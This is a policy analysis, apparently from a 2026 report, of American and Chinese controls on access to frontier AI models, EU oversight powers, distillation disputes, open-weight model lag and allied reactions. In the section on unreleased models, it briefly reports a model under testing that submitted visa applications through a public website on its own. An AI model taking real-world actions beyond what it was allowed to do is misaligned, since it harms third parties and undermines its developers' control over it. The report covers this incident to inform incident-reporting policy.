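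The designation gave the government leverage even without a final victory. RUSI argues that a designated company can hardly refuse to give officials voluntary access, because it has to consider what they might do next. The June order added the threat of export controls.

The government can offer rewards too. It is a large customer, and three days after signing the executive order Trump issued a memorandum telling national security agencies to make the best models widely available to their staff. A company that helps choose the trusted partners, or becomes one, gains an advantage over its competitors. RUSI also mentions the government's 10 per cent stake in the chipmaker Intel as a precedent that officials might follow with AI companies. A developer that depends on the government's goodwill has good reason to agree when officials ask it to keep a model from foreigners, even though none of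 these tools was designed to control foreign access.

### The EU's published powers

Governments elsewhere also want to examine frontier models. Under articles 91 and 92 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission's AI Office can demand documents from a developer, and it can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so.

| | American framework | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Basis | An executive order and an unpublished framework | A published law |
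| Models covered | Closed models above a classified threshold | General-purpose models offered in the EU, with stricter duties for those trained with more than 10^25 operations |
| Timing | Up to 30 days before trusted partners get the model | Mainly once the model is on the European market |
| Can the developer refuse? | Formally yes | No; the Commission can fine it up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, or €15 million if that is more |
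| Influence over who gets the model | Yes, through the choice of partners | None before release |

RUSI considers the contrast between published and classified criteria central. A developer can read the European law, predict what the AI Office may ask for and challenge it in court. But the EU has power only over models that companies sell in Europe, and it cannot make Anthropic offer Mythos there. The European rules are also vague in places. An accompanying code of practice requires "appropriate access" for outside evaluators without defining it. Developers also hesitate to show the AI Office more than they must because it regulates them. The informal American arrangement has so far been much more powerful than the European law in securing early access.

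### Is staged access worth the cost?

The government argues on security grounds that a model able to find thousands of software flaws helps both attackers and defenders, so defenders should have it first. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), a fact sheet on the June order, prioritizes protecting military and civilian government systems. One reason to take the danger seriously is Anthropic's report that in late 2025 a Chinese state-sponsored group used a commercially available model to automate most of an operation against about thirty targets.

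But the government's preview uses up some of the time that defenders gain. If the estimates of China's lag that Ferren cites are right, a full 30-day preview takes between an eighth and a third of the American lead before the companies that maintain the software can start work. The actual loss may be smaller, because a developer can finish its own testing during the same weeks.

RUSI, a think tank, accepts that tiers of access can be sensible. A developer can vet users, give trusted experts a version with fewer safeguards, and control where they use it. But RUSI objects to tiers that lack published criteria or a right of appeal, and expects them to cause three kinds of harm.

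Anthropic, OpenAI and governments already have their own separate access tiers, and some security researchers do not know what kind of access a company has given them. This makes it hard to compare test results and may leave the people who check a model's safety with less access than its customers. Common definitions of access would solve much of the problem without requiring anyone to reveal classified tests.

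Exclusion is the drawback that matters most for relations between states. Foreign defenders receive fixes to widely used software, but nobody in Glasswing is likely to scan the software of a Portuguese hospital or a Kenyan tax office. Excluded governments may turn to their own models or to Chinese ones. An article in War on the Rocks makes a similar point about unpredictable pauses in access to American models, and concludes that Washington needs a formal review body of the kind the June order rules out. A formal body could still exclude foreigners, but they would know the rules in advance and could plan around them.

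RUSI uses "capture" to mean that a government can shape what a company sells by pressing it alone, when companies have no common standard to help them resist together. The treatment of Anthropic and OpenAI supports this. The Center for American Progress describes a more extreme hypothetical, in which the White House makes the Republican Party a trusted partner before an election and leaves out the Democrats. There is no evidence that this has happened, but the example shows why keeping the partners secret is harder to defend than keeping the tests secret. A hostile hacker could learn something useful from the test questions but very little from a list of banks and software companies.

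### Models that companies never release

Staged access depends on companies eventually releasing their models. If developers keep their strongest models for their own staff, most of the arrangement does not apply to those models. The 30-day preview is counted back from a planned release to partners, and in August officials encouraged companies to submit models as close to release as possible. A company may ask for an assessment of a model still in development, but the order does not require it to.

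If a company kept a new model for internal use, foreign governments would lose the most visibility into it. They could not buy access, and the EU's powers, which cover models on its market, might be of little use against a model that stays inside a laboratory in California. Washington could not threaten to cut off a service these governments never had, but it could still offer access as an inducement, which might be valuable if only a few allies could use the model. The company would gain an advantage over every customer and competitor, and could use the model to build the next one.

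A model can affect people outside the company before it is released. Anthropic told the State Department in October that a model it was testing had submitted 20 visa applications through a public website, 19 of them in August. Aydogan (2026) reports in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* that the task force responded by declaring that companies must report and repair such incidents, though it named no penalty for failing to. In November its members were still working on national reporting standards (Constantin, 2026, *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting*). Mackenzie Arnold, of the legal research group LawAI, wants mandatory reporting, powers to investigate serious incidents and more government insight into how companies use models internally. Under the current reporting plans, only the US government would receive that information,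 so allies would depend on it for warnings.

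## China's draft export controls on AI models, October 2026

On 16 October 2026 two Chinese ministries proposed requiring companies to obtain a licence before exporting the most advanced AI technology. Beijing had less to withhold than Washington, because most leading Chinese developers publish their models' weights, while the American measures of 2026 concerned models that companies keep on their own servers. The proposal worried foreign users of Chinese models, but it leaves API access unrestricted and promises automatic approval for open-weight releases. If officials apply it as they have described it, most of those users will notice no difference.

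### A draft catalogue, and a registration duty already in force

China's catalogue of controlled technologies has a prohibited list, which companies may not export, and a restricted list, which they may export only with a licence. China's Ministry of Commerce (2026) and the Ministry of Science and Technology proposed adding 40 technologies to the catalogue in Announcement No. 48. Of these, 23 concern AI and the rest concern solar power and biomedicine. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) counts 14 additions to the prohibited list and 26 to the restricted one. The public could comment until 15 November. No notice of adoption had appeared by early December, so the additions were apparently still a proposal.

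The same announcement requires companies to register with the ministry before exporting any technology described in the draft. They must say who will receive it, in which country, for what purpose and at roughly what price. The requirement took effect immediately and will last until the revised catalogue takes effect. It applies when a company sells the technology abroad, licenses it for use abroad or comes under foreign control. It also covers deals begun but not completed by 16 October, and the ministry can add other cases by notice.

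Companies decide for themselves whether their technology fits the draft's descriptions, according to the ministry's answers to reporters (2026). The announcement mentions no approval step, so registration is closer to a customs declaration than to a licence, but registration does give officials advance notice of a transfer they may want to stop.

### Which models would need a licence

The draft restricts the core technology of a large model if the model passes any one of three thresholds: 10^26 operations of training compute, 2 trillion parameters (roughly, weights), or a place among the ten most capable models in the world. Rong (2026) names four models that pass at least one threshold in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, an analysis for the Chinese magazine Nanfengchuang. TMTPost's *10万亿参数大模型，注定要被关进笼子里* gives the exact sizes of the Alibaba and Moonshot models below.

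| Model | Developer | Parameters | Threshold passed | Weights published? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-Max | Alibaba | 3.5 trillion | Size | Yes, in an open version |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | 2.8 trillion | Size | Yes |
| ERNIE 5.0 | Baidu | More than 2 trillion | Size | No |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | DeepSeek | 1.6 trillion | Top ten | Yes |

Rong does not list any model as passing the compute threshold, which is harder to reach than the threshold for size. A common estimate of training compute is

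C ≈ 6 × N × D

where *N* is the number of parameters the model uses for each token and *D* is the number of tokens in its training data. Many large models use only a small part of their weights at a time. A model that uses 50 billion parameters per token and trains on 30 trillion tokens needs about 9 × 10^24 operations, less than a tenth of the threshold, even if it has 3 trillion parameters in all.

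American chip controls also make the compute threshold harder to reach. At 40 per cent of their rated 16-bit speed, the 2,048 H800s that DeepSeek used for its 2025 breakthrough would need almost four years to perform 10^26 operations. China's draft resembles the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, which the United States later dropped. That rule also set a threshold of 10^26 operations for closed models and exempted open-weight models.

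The top-ten threshold avoids the constant revision that the American limits on encryption and chips needed, because a model that falls out of the top ten no longer meets this test. But the threshold is hard for companies to plan around. Rankings differ, Rong does not say which one would count, and a model's place can change the week a rival releases a better one.

The draft also restricts models of any size trained on "important data", a category in Chinese data law. It sets performance thresholds for agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks in many steps. One covers systems that can break a job into at least 20 linked subtasks and complete at least 90 per cent of them. Another covers systems in which at least 60 agents work together. Rong expects some work agents from Tencent, Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu (also known as Z.AI) to come under these controls if the companies transfer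 them or install them abroad.

The restricted list also includes chip designs and the technology for linking more than 10,000 AI chips. It does not include finished chips, so Huawei could still sell processors abroad. But a Chinese company would need a licence to build a complete data centre with more than 10,000 chips for a customer in the Gulf or South-East Asia. China would then control the same kind of project that the United States controls through its chip licences.

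### What companies could not export at all

The draft would ban exports of models trained on China's "core data", the most sensitive category, and of high-performance agents built mainly for defence, critical infrastructure or central government work. It would also ban exports of technology that uses AI to generate and alter malicious code. Technology that uses AI to find software flaws would go on the restricted list instead, presumably because defenders need it as much as attackers do.

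These two cyber entries may be hard to separate, because most strong coding models, like Fable 5, can do some of both. If officials applied the ban to any model able to write malware, Chinese developers could publish almost no frontier models. But the draft names a particular technology, not general models with that ability, and the ministry's explanation does not suggest the broader reading.

The ban on models trained on core data could be a more practical obstacle. The ministry has promised automatic licences for restricted technology, but prohibited technology cannot be licensed. A developer that trained a model on trillions of words from many sources would need to be sure that none of that text counted as core data.

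### The next large open-weight release

The draft does not cover technology that companies have already put in the public domain, for example by publishing weights or academic papers, so anyone may keep using and copying Moonshot's Kimi K3. The exemption probably does not extend to what Moonshot has kept private. Published weights reveal little about how a company prepared its data or ran its training, and selling that knowledge to a foreign company could still require a licence.

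A new model is not yet public, so it needs a different exemption. If Moonshot finished a successor to Kimi K3 with 4 trillion parameters today, it would register the release and then publish the weights. Once the draft is adopted, the company would also need a licence, but Xinhua's *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (2026) reports that open-source releases will qualify for automatic licences, which are approved more or less on filing. Once the weights were online, they would be in the public domain and outside the catalogue. Caixin's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026) gives the same interpretation of the draft.

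The first releases went smoothly. DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and completed both open releases and licensing abroad by 22 October, according to Yuyuan Tantian's *谭谈：“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事*, a commentary from a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster. The account has an incentive to report good news, but EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) supports its claim, reporting that the weights of a new Z.AI model had become available within a week of the announcement.

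Under the draft, the government would know about each large open-weight release beforehand and would have a legal procedure for refusing it. Until now, Chinese companies could upload their weights without first getting a licence. If officials stopped granting the licence automatically, they could hold back a model without a new law.

### Controlling where the model is, or who uses it

The Chinese ministry's test is whether restricted technology leaves China. For example, a bank in Jakarta might want to use a large Alibaba model whose weights are not public. If the bank sends prompts to Alibaba's computers in China, the weights stay there and Alibaba needs no licence. If Alibaba installs the model in the bank's data centre, it needs a licence. If Alibaba runs the model in its own data centre in Indonesia, it also needs a licence but can get it automatically, because the ministry considers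 the risk easier to control there. The catalogue does not apply if the bank downloads a model that Alibaba has already published.

The American letter of June 2026 would have treated the first of these arrangements as an export, even though the weights stay on the provider's computers.

| | American letter, June 2026 | Chinese draft, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What needs a licence | Any foreigner's use of two named models | Transfer of restricted AI technology out of China |
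| API use from abroad | Covered | Not covered |
| Use by a foreigner inside the country | Covered | Not covered, since nothing leaves China |
| Installation on a customer's computers abroad | Covered | Covered |
| Form | A private letter to one company | A public draft with a month for comments |
| Effect on current users | Loss of both models within hours | None |

Controlling who holds a model is much easier than controlling its use. Alibaba knows when it ships a model to Jakarta, but Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreigners. Custody rules also do not affect the exporting country's own customers, and they let its companies keep earning money abroad.

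They protect less, however, because a foreign hacker can use a hosted model without having its weights, and a foreign laboratory can distil it. Beijing may worry less about distillation than Washington does because American models are still ahead, so Chinese developers have more to gain from it than to lose.

The draft also favours online access, the form that a government can most easily withdraw. A customer who cannot install an advanced Chinese model locally may use it over the internet instead, and Beijing could later order the provider to cut that customer off. The draft does not threaten to do this, and as long as developers keep publishing their weights, customers can avoid the risk by downloading a model. If open releases stopped, China would gain the kind of power over foreign users that the United States showed in June.

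Even then, a Chinese cut-off would work more slowly than the American one did. If Beijing blocked the successor to Kimi K3, everyone who had downloaded Kimi K3 could keep using it, and would fall behind only as other developers released better models. The cut-off would therefore be more like refusing the next shipment of chips than closing a gas pipeline.

### TikTok and Manus

Beijing has used the catalogue to influence an American deal before. In August 2020 Donald Trump was trying to force the Chinese company ByteDance to sell TikTok's business in the United States. On 28 August the two ministries added technology for personalised recommendations to the restricted list. ByteDance then needed a licence to hand over the algorithm that chooses TikTok's videos, and the sale stalled. When ByteDance gave up control of the American business in January 2026, it reportedly licensed the algorithm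 instead of selling it.

The spokesperson called the new draft routine, noting that the ministries have revised the catalogue several times since 2001. In July 2025 they added technologies for making lithium-ion batteries. CSET's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025) describes the addition as a sign of China's confidence that it leads the world in these technologies. Adding large models may show similar confidence, though the leading AI developers are still American.

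The case of Manus, a start-up that built AI agents in China, probably had more to do with the 2026 draft. Manus moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore in the summer of 2025. In December the American company Meta announced it would buy Manus for $2 billion to $2.5 billion, and Chinese authorities began investigating within two weeks. In April 2026 the office that reviews foreign investments for security risks prohibited the purchase and told the parties to undo it. Manus announced in August that it was independent again.

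Rong describes the Singapore company as a shell through which Manus packaged technology developed in China for sale to an American buyer. The Chinese government stopped the deal only after Meta had announced it, and had to use its review of foreign investment to do so. The new rules would let it act earlier. Regulations on Chinese investment abroad took effect on 1 July 2026, and the October announcement requires a company to register if it transfers listed technology to a foreign entity or comes under foreign control.

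The entries on agents could matter more to a future company like Manus than the limits on model size. Manus's product ran largely on other companies' models, including Anthropic's, so a limit on model size would not have covered it.

### Beijing's reasons, and how others read them

The ministry gives security as its main reason. It says hackers could use AI-written malicious code to attack infrastructure, defence and government systems, and that such tools would be especially dangerous if non-state groups acquired them. It adds that other major economies already control these technologies and that the revision does not target any specific country, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026).

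The security argument explains the ban on malicious-code technology well, but explains the limits on large models less well. A 2-trillion-parameter model is no more dangerous when Alibaba installs it in a foreign bank than when Alibaba publishes it for everyone, yet the draft treats publication more leniently. The aim of keeping valuable technology under Chinese control explains this difference better. An open release at least wins users and goodwill around the world, while a private sale to a foreign company may mainly strengthen a competitor.

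Chinese commentators are more open about this than the ministry. Rong writes that putting technology sovereignty first is now a principle of Chinese AI governance, and that the control list gives China leverage in international negotiations on AI. Several Chinese AI companies were raising large sums or preparing to sell shares in Hong Kong. Rong argues that the state needed to define the country's core assets before these companies expanded abroad, so that they would know what they were allowed to do.

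Foreign commentators concentrated on the future of open-weight models. In France, Saillofest (2026) asked in *Pékin prépare un contrôle inédit sur l’exportation de ses modèles d’IA* whether the draft meant the end of large Chinese open-source models. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) presented the draft as one of China's efforts to keep technology that matters in its competition with Washington. DIGITIMES's *China's proposed AI export controls target top-ranked foundation models, advanced agents* (2026) described the draft as setting clearer limits on how Chinese AI companies can expand abroad.

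The Straits Times' *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) argues that Beijing is letting open models flow while making clear that it can stop them. This reading fits the evidence best, because the broad exemptions make an early end to open releases unlikely, but officials would have little need for advance notice of each release if they never meant to interfere. The column adds that a real cut-off might hurt foreign start-ups and research institutions even more than China's own industry.

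#### The argument over open release

Chinese officials have promoted open models for years, and the ministry says it wants to support open-source innovation. Yuyuan Tantian also defends open models on safety grounds. Training a leading model may take tens of thousands of chips, but testing it takes far fewer, so publishing the weights lets many more researchers and governments look for dangers. The account contrasts this view with an American belief that advanced AI is safe only in a few hands.

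The point about testing is fair, but published weights also let anyone remove a model's safeguards, and the developer cannot withdraw the model if testers find something alarming. The ministry's concern about non-state groups applies fully to a model that anyone may download. The draft therefore contains two policies that will be harder to combine as Chinese models improve. If a future model were as good at hacking as Mythos 5, officials would have to decide whether to keep licensing such releases automatically.

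Free models have brought Chinese developers many foreign users, but they also limit China's leverage over those users. As long as users can download the weights, China can threaten to withhold only future improvements.

Officials began work on the draft in the first half of 2026 and consulted research institutes, industry groups and leading companies. Two lawyers who took part told Yuyuan Tantian that the ministries had kept adjusting the technical limits and that many of the companies' requests were in the published version. Those discussions probably contributed to the broad exemptions. Companies now want more detailed instructions on how to comply.

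The American order against Anthropic probably does not fully explain the draft, given when work on the draft began. Chinese trade officials did notice this, as a bulletin from a trade promotion centre in Shenzhen (2026) listed the order on 22 June and its withdrawal on 6 July.

In the draft, the ministry also offers an inducement by promising easier exports for cooperation among members of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which China proposed. This promise treats members better than other countries, although Yuyuan Tantian criticises Washington for dividing countries into camps. The promise's value will depend on how strict the ordinary licences turn out to be.

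### Talks between Washington and Beijing

American and Chinese officials held their first formal meeting on the risks of AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. In October 2026, China's commerce ministry called for further talks between countries, based on equality and mutual respect, about AI technology spreading or escaping control.

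Announcement No. 48 would do little to help either government learn of an accident in the other country. The registration form covers buyers, purposes and prices, but not incidents. Neither the announcement nor the American plans for incident reporting include provisions for warning foreign governments.

Any agreement to notify each other would also work better for hosted models than for open ones. If an agent running on Alibaba's servers broke into an American company's systems, Alibaba would have records of the agent's actions. If someone in a third country did the same with a downloaded copy of Qwen, Alibaba might not know about it, and Beijing would then have nothing to report.

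China and the United States may bargain over export controls sooner than over safety. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, a note of 2 December 2026, says Washington is choosing between making deals with China and strictly enforcing its controls on chips and computing, and predicts a policy somewhere in between. If Washington prefers deals, Beijing could offer to relax its AI catalogue, as it relaxed its rare-earth rules in 2025. But the offer would be worth much less. The rare-earth rules left American carmakers short of magnets within weeks, whereas American companies that lost access to new Chinese models could buy better ones at home, though usually at a higher price.

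## What those cut off from American models can use instead

American AI companies were excluding users in China well before Washington tried to control access to models, so China is the longest test of whether denying access stays effective. Chinese developers now publish models that trail the best American ones by several months, and people anywhere can download them. But some of these models gained part of their ability by training on answers from the American models they compete with. The delay hardly matters for most office work but matters much more for defending computer systems, which is one reason America's allies have begun to look for alternatives of their own.

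### Company rules against Chinese users

OpenAI did not officially serve China, but developers there used its API. In June 2024 the company told them that it would block their access from July, BNN Bloomberg (2024) reported. Alibaba and Zhipu quickly posted notices inviting these developers to switch to their models. Lu reports in *OpenAI Pulls the Plug on China* that Hong Kong, Russia, Iran and North Korea were also missing from OpenAI's list of supported places.

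Blocking users by location does not stop a Chinese company from opening an account through a foreign subsidiary. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) therefore bars any organisation in which companies from an unsupported region own more than 50 per cent, directly or indirectly. If a Beijing company owns 60 per cent of a Singapore firm, Anthropic will not serve that firm anywhere. Anthropic argued that Chinese law can compel such firms to cooperate with intelligence services, and that they might use its models to train competing ones.

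These were company rules that no American law required at the time. Free Malaysia Today's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025) credits the absence of American products with spurring the growth of Chinese models. That absence probably helped, but Alibaba and Baidu were already investing heavily in AI, and nobody can say how many customers they would have lost to OpenAI in an open market.

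### How distillation works

Distillation starts with a list of questions. A developer sends them to a strong "teacher" model, throws away the poor answers and trains a weaker "student" model on the rest. For each answer, training reduces the quantity

loss = −(1/T) × Σ ln p(yₜ)

where *T* is the number of tokens in the teacher's answer and p(yₜ) is the probability that the student gave to the teacher's token at position *t*. If the student gave that token a probability of 1 per cent, it adds 4.6 to the sum. At 50 per cent it adds only 0.7. After many answers, the student becomes likelier to write what the teacher would have written. The developer can also have the teacher grade the student's own attempts and train on the grades.

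A small number of good answers from an American model can help train another model. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, describes how researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1. They had another OpenAI model translate them and used the resulting 10,750 examples to further train a version of Alibaba's Qwen. The researchers warned that relying too much on distillation, or training on another model's answers, could leave developers dependent on other companies' breakthroughs.

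The technique is legal and common, and American companies use it to make smaller versions of their own models. The dispute is about developers who train competing models on answers from Claude or GPT without permission, which the providers' terms forbid.

### The accusations against Chinese developers

In February 2026 OpenAI told the House China committee that it had seen signs that DeepSeek was still trying to distil OpenAI's models (Defense One, 2026). The same month, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026). It attributed over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek, based on internet addresses, payment patterns and account data, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot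 staff.

At 2,000 tokens each, sixteen million exchanges would come to 32 billion tokens, only 0.16 per cent of the 20 trillion on which a large model might train. Distilled text on that scale cannot replace the main body of training data, but it can improve particular skills, such as coding, near the end of training. At $25 per million tokens, the price of Anthropic's Opus, it would cost only $800,000.

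The American government made a stronger claim in September. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) named six developers, adding Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to the three Anthropic had named. The agencies called distillation the core of the companies' strategy and thought the Chinese government was probably aware of it. They reported that Moonshot had trained Kimi K3 on "significant" data from Fable 5. At the end of the month, OpenAI also accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*).

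The agencies' public evidence has weaknesses. The agencies list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 that September, months after R1 came out. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, but they do not explain the discrepancy. Their list of models that Moonshot distilled includes GPT-oss-20b, an open-weight model that OpenAI released for free.

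#### What the Chinese side answered

China's foreign ministry called the accusations unfounded (ABC News, *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*, 2026). The commerce ministry said that distillation was a neutral technique, that American companies had distilled Chinese models too, and that China would retaliate if Washington used the issue to suppress Chinese companies (Chen and Li, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, 2026). Privately, at talks in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials said they were open to acting against real theft of intellectual property but made no concrete promises.

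Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, replied by joking that Moonshot must have trained a frontier model in 15 days, since Fable 5 went public on 1 July and Kimi K3 launched on 15 July (Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*). The dates are a good argument against the claim that Kimi K3 is simply a copy of Fable 5, but a weaker one against the charge that Moonshot used Fable's answers in the last stage of training. Fable had also been available for three days in June, and Anthropic had earlier seen MiniMax redirect nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours.

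Moonshot's head of enterprise business, Huang Zhenxin, attributed K3's performance to new architecture, including a design that uses only 16 of the model's 896 specialised parts at a time. *Kimi K3火了，月之暗面回应争议* (李, 2026) also reports that Dean Ball, who had by then joined OpenAI, criticised K3's release but accepted that distillation could not account for its performance.

An American official told Reuters that distillation was the main reason Chinese models had caught up, while two people who know the Chinese companies' work called it one factor among several. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* describes most distillation as fairly benign, because developers often use a model just to clean up data they already have. It says the campaigns Anthropic described had a very mixed effect.

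### Measures against distillation

So far American companies have done more to stop distillation than Congress or the White House. On 22 April a House committee approved a bill that would list the companies responsible for distillation and authorise sanctions against them, and the next day the White House issued a memorandum on the practice (Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*). As of mid-October the government had not added any Chinese developer to its trade blacklist because of distillation (Zhou 2026, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*).

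Zhou describes the defences Anthropic announced that month. The company made it harder to extract a model's step-by-step reasoning, which is especially useful for training. It also built a detection system that wrongly flags fewer than one case in a thousand, and began to charge for some malicious requests even when they returned nothing usable. Anthropic reported that these measures cut the reasoning outsiders could extract by 90 to 99 per cent. It admitted that they cost it revenue and could disrupt honest customers, and it asked other American providers to do the same, since distillers could otherwise move to a less protected model.

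The September advisory recommends that providers subtly alter their answers when they suspect distillation, which is more troubling for foreign customers. A laboratory in Lyon that sends thousands of similar questions for honest research might then receive worse answers without knowing it.

The delay to Z.AI's next flagship, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, is a sign that the defences work. But a developer that can no longer learn as much from its rivals can still improve its models through its own engineering. The Business Times reported that on 23 November Z.AI released GLM-5.4, built on an existing model a quarter the size of the delayed flagship, and said that a new design let it match much larger models.

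None of this affects models that are already public. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can only work at other points in the chain.

### How many months behind?

The usual way to measure the lag is to find when a closed model first reached the best open-weight model's score. If an open model released in June matches a closed one released in March, the lag is three months. The result depends heavily on the choice of tests.

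*Open-weight models*, a collection of findings from the American research institute Epoch AI, puts the average lag of open-weight models since January 2026 at four months as of late May. The estimate uses an index that combines many benchmarks, and Epoch AI compares the gap in ability to the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. *How far behind is open-source AI?* uses a different index, from the company Artificial Analysis, and finds that Z.AI's GLM-5.2 lags by 3.4 months.

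Open models appear further behind on tests that developers have not seen. *How far behind are open models?* compares models on 17 benchmarks and finds open ones four to six months behind when the questions are public, but eight to ten months behind when they are private. This is probably because developers train their models, deliberately or not, on material that resembles the public tests. CAISI, the American government's testing centre, put DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind, using a set of tests that included some with unpublished questions. The Artificial Analysis index puts the stronger version of the same model only 2.2 months behind.

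| Source | What it measured | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| *How far behind is open-source AI?* | General index, June 2026 | 3.4 months |
| Epoch AI | General index, January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 on nine benchmarks | About 8 months |
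| Epoch AI | Cyber abilities, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

Kimi K3 then beat Fable 5 in a test of front-end coding (building the part of a website that users see), but it did much worse in cybersecurity. Moonshot planned to publish K3's weights on 27 July, only 48 days after Anthropic first released Fable 5. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) declared the race reset, but all these performance comparisons leave out models that American companies have not released.

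### Who uses Chinese models

On OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to hundreds of models, Chinese models rose from under 2 per cent of weekly use in October 2024 to more than 45 per cent in April 2026, according to ORF Middle East. Chen and Li, writing in Chinese state media, report that by early September Chinese models had led American ones there for 19 weeks in a row.

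These figures exaggerate the Chinese share of the whole market. Most large companies buy directly from OpenAI, Anthropic or a cloud provider, and OpenRouter does not count those sales. OpenRouter's customers are also the most likely to shop around, and some popular Chinese models were free to use in coding tools. Use of Tencent's model, the leader in early September, had risen by 379 per cent in a single week, which looks more like people trying it out than settled use.

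Downloads are a better sign of independence, because nobody can withdraw a downloaded model. A study by researchers from MIT and Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, found that models from Chinese developers made up about 17 per cent of the site's downloads in the year to August 2025, slightly more than those from American developers. These figures are a year out of date, and a download does not show whether anyone used the model.

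Price is a large part of the attraction. ORF Middle East puts DeepSeek V4 at about one seventh of the price of Claude Opus 4.7. The saving per task can be smaller, because a cheaper model may need more tokens to do the same job. CAISI found that V4 cost from 53 per cent less to 41 per cent more than a small OpenAI model, depending on which of seven benchmarks it was completing.

### Why the same lag is worse in cyber defence

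If a ministry that uses AI mostly to summarise letters lost access to American models and switched to an open-weight one, it would return to roughly the quality it had a few months earlier, which was presumably adequate. ORF Middle East argues that open-weight models are already good enough for most business tasks.

Cyber defence depends on finding flaws before attackers do. Suppose a new closed model can find a certain kind of flaw, and open models can do so six months later. An organisation with early access to the closed model has six months to repair its systems before the same ability is free to download. An excluded organisation gets the ability at the same time as criminals, so if repairs take two months, its systems are exposed for those two months. The danger is greatest for software that no Glasswing member is checking.

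AISI, the British testing institute, calls this interval preparation time. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* gives AISI's estimate as four to seven months, down from six to ten. Epoch AI's later figure of six to seven months is at the upper end of that range, so it is unclear whether the interval is still shrinking.

Defenders sometimes have only days to act, because open-source projects often publish the code for a fix before the update reaches users, and an attacker can study the fix to work out the flaw. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, had used such fixes to build working attacks on six Firefox releases, for about $1,000 each.

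American models still lead at exploiting software flaws. Kimi K3 trailed the best of them by a wide margin when the British and American institutes tested it together, though it did better than GLM-5.2 (The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*). CAISI cautions that K3's overall score rests on a single benchmark of 41 tasks. The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain the gap, which is plausible because American models refuse many requests for attack code, leaving few examples for a model trained on their outputs to learn from. K3 itself refused nothing, so anyone who uses it can draw on whatever abilities it has.

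### The allies and the Evian summit

Governments friendly to the United States began to worry before the June order. When Anthropic gave its first Mythos model to about 50 organisations in April, Germany's central bank publicly asked for European access. The Swiss financial regulator feared the opposite, that wide availability of such models would endanger the financial system. India's finance minister called an emergency meeting with the central bank and the national payments company. In May a Singaporean minister told parliament that the government had no direct access to Mythos and that people should not assume it would always get new models early. According to ORF Middle East, the White House had meanwhile blocked a plan to extend access to 120 organisations. In June Anthropic made a larger extension, to about 150 new organisations in more than fifteen countries.

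The leaders of the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, met at Evian in France from 15 to 17 June, while Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were still switched off. Mark Carney's reported warning against relying on American AI reflected a wider concern. Li (2026) described in *G7 AI fight moves to who controls frontier model access* how the debate had moved from safety pledges to who may use the most powerful systems and whether a government can switch them off. Key (2026) warned in *What Trump's Anthropic AI ban means for Britain* that if such orders became frequent, companies that build on American models would always be a step behind.

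The allies regained access to Fable 5 two weeks after the summit, but only because Washington lifted the order for everyone. The dispute over British testing in September showed that even a close ally still had no settled access to new models. Any assurances the leaders gave each other at Evian did not amount to a rule allies could rely on.

### Three national programmes

The European Commission had planned its 2026 technological sovereignty package around a Cloud and AI Development Act and a second Chips Act. The money for training large models comes mainly from a plan announced in 2025 to raise €20 billion for up to five "gigafactories", each with about 100,000 advanced chips. The €20 billion is about a third of the $65 billion that Anthropic raised in a single funding round.

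Britain has set up a Sovereign AI Unit with up to £500 million to invest in domestic companies and research. The country's most powerful public AI computer, Isambard-AI in Bristol, has 5,448 Nvidia chips. Without much more computing power than that, any British sovereign model would have to be modest.

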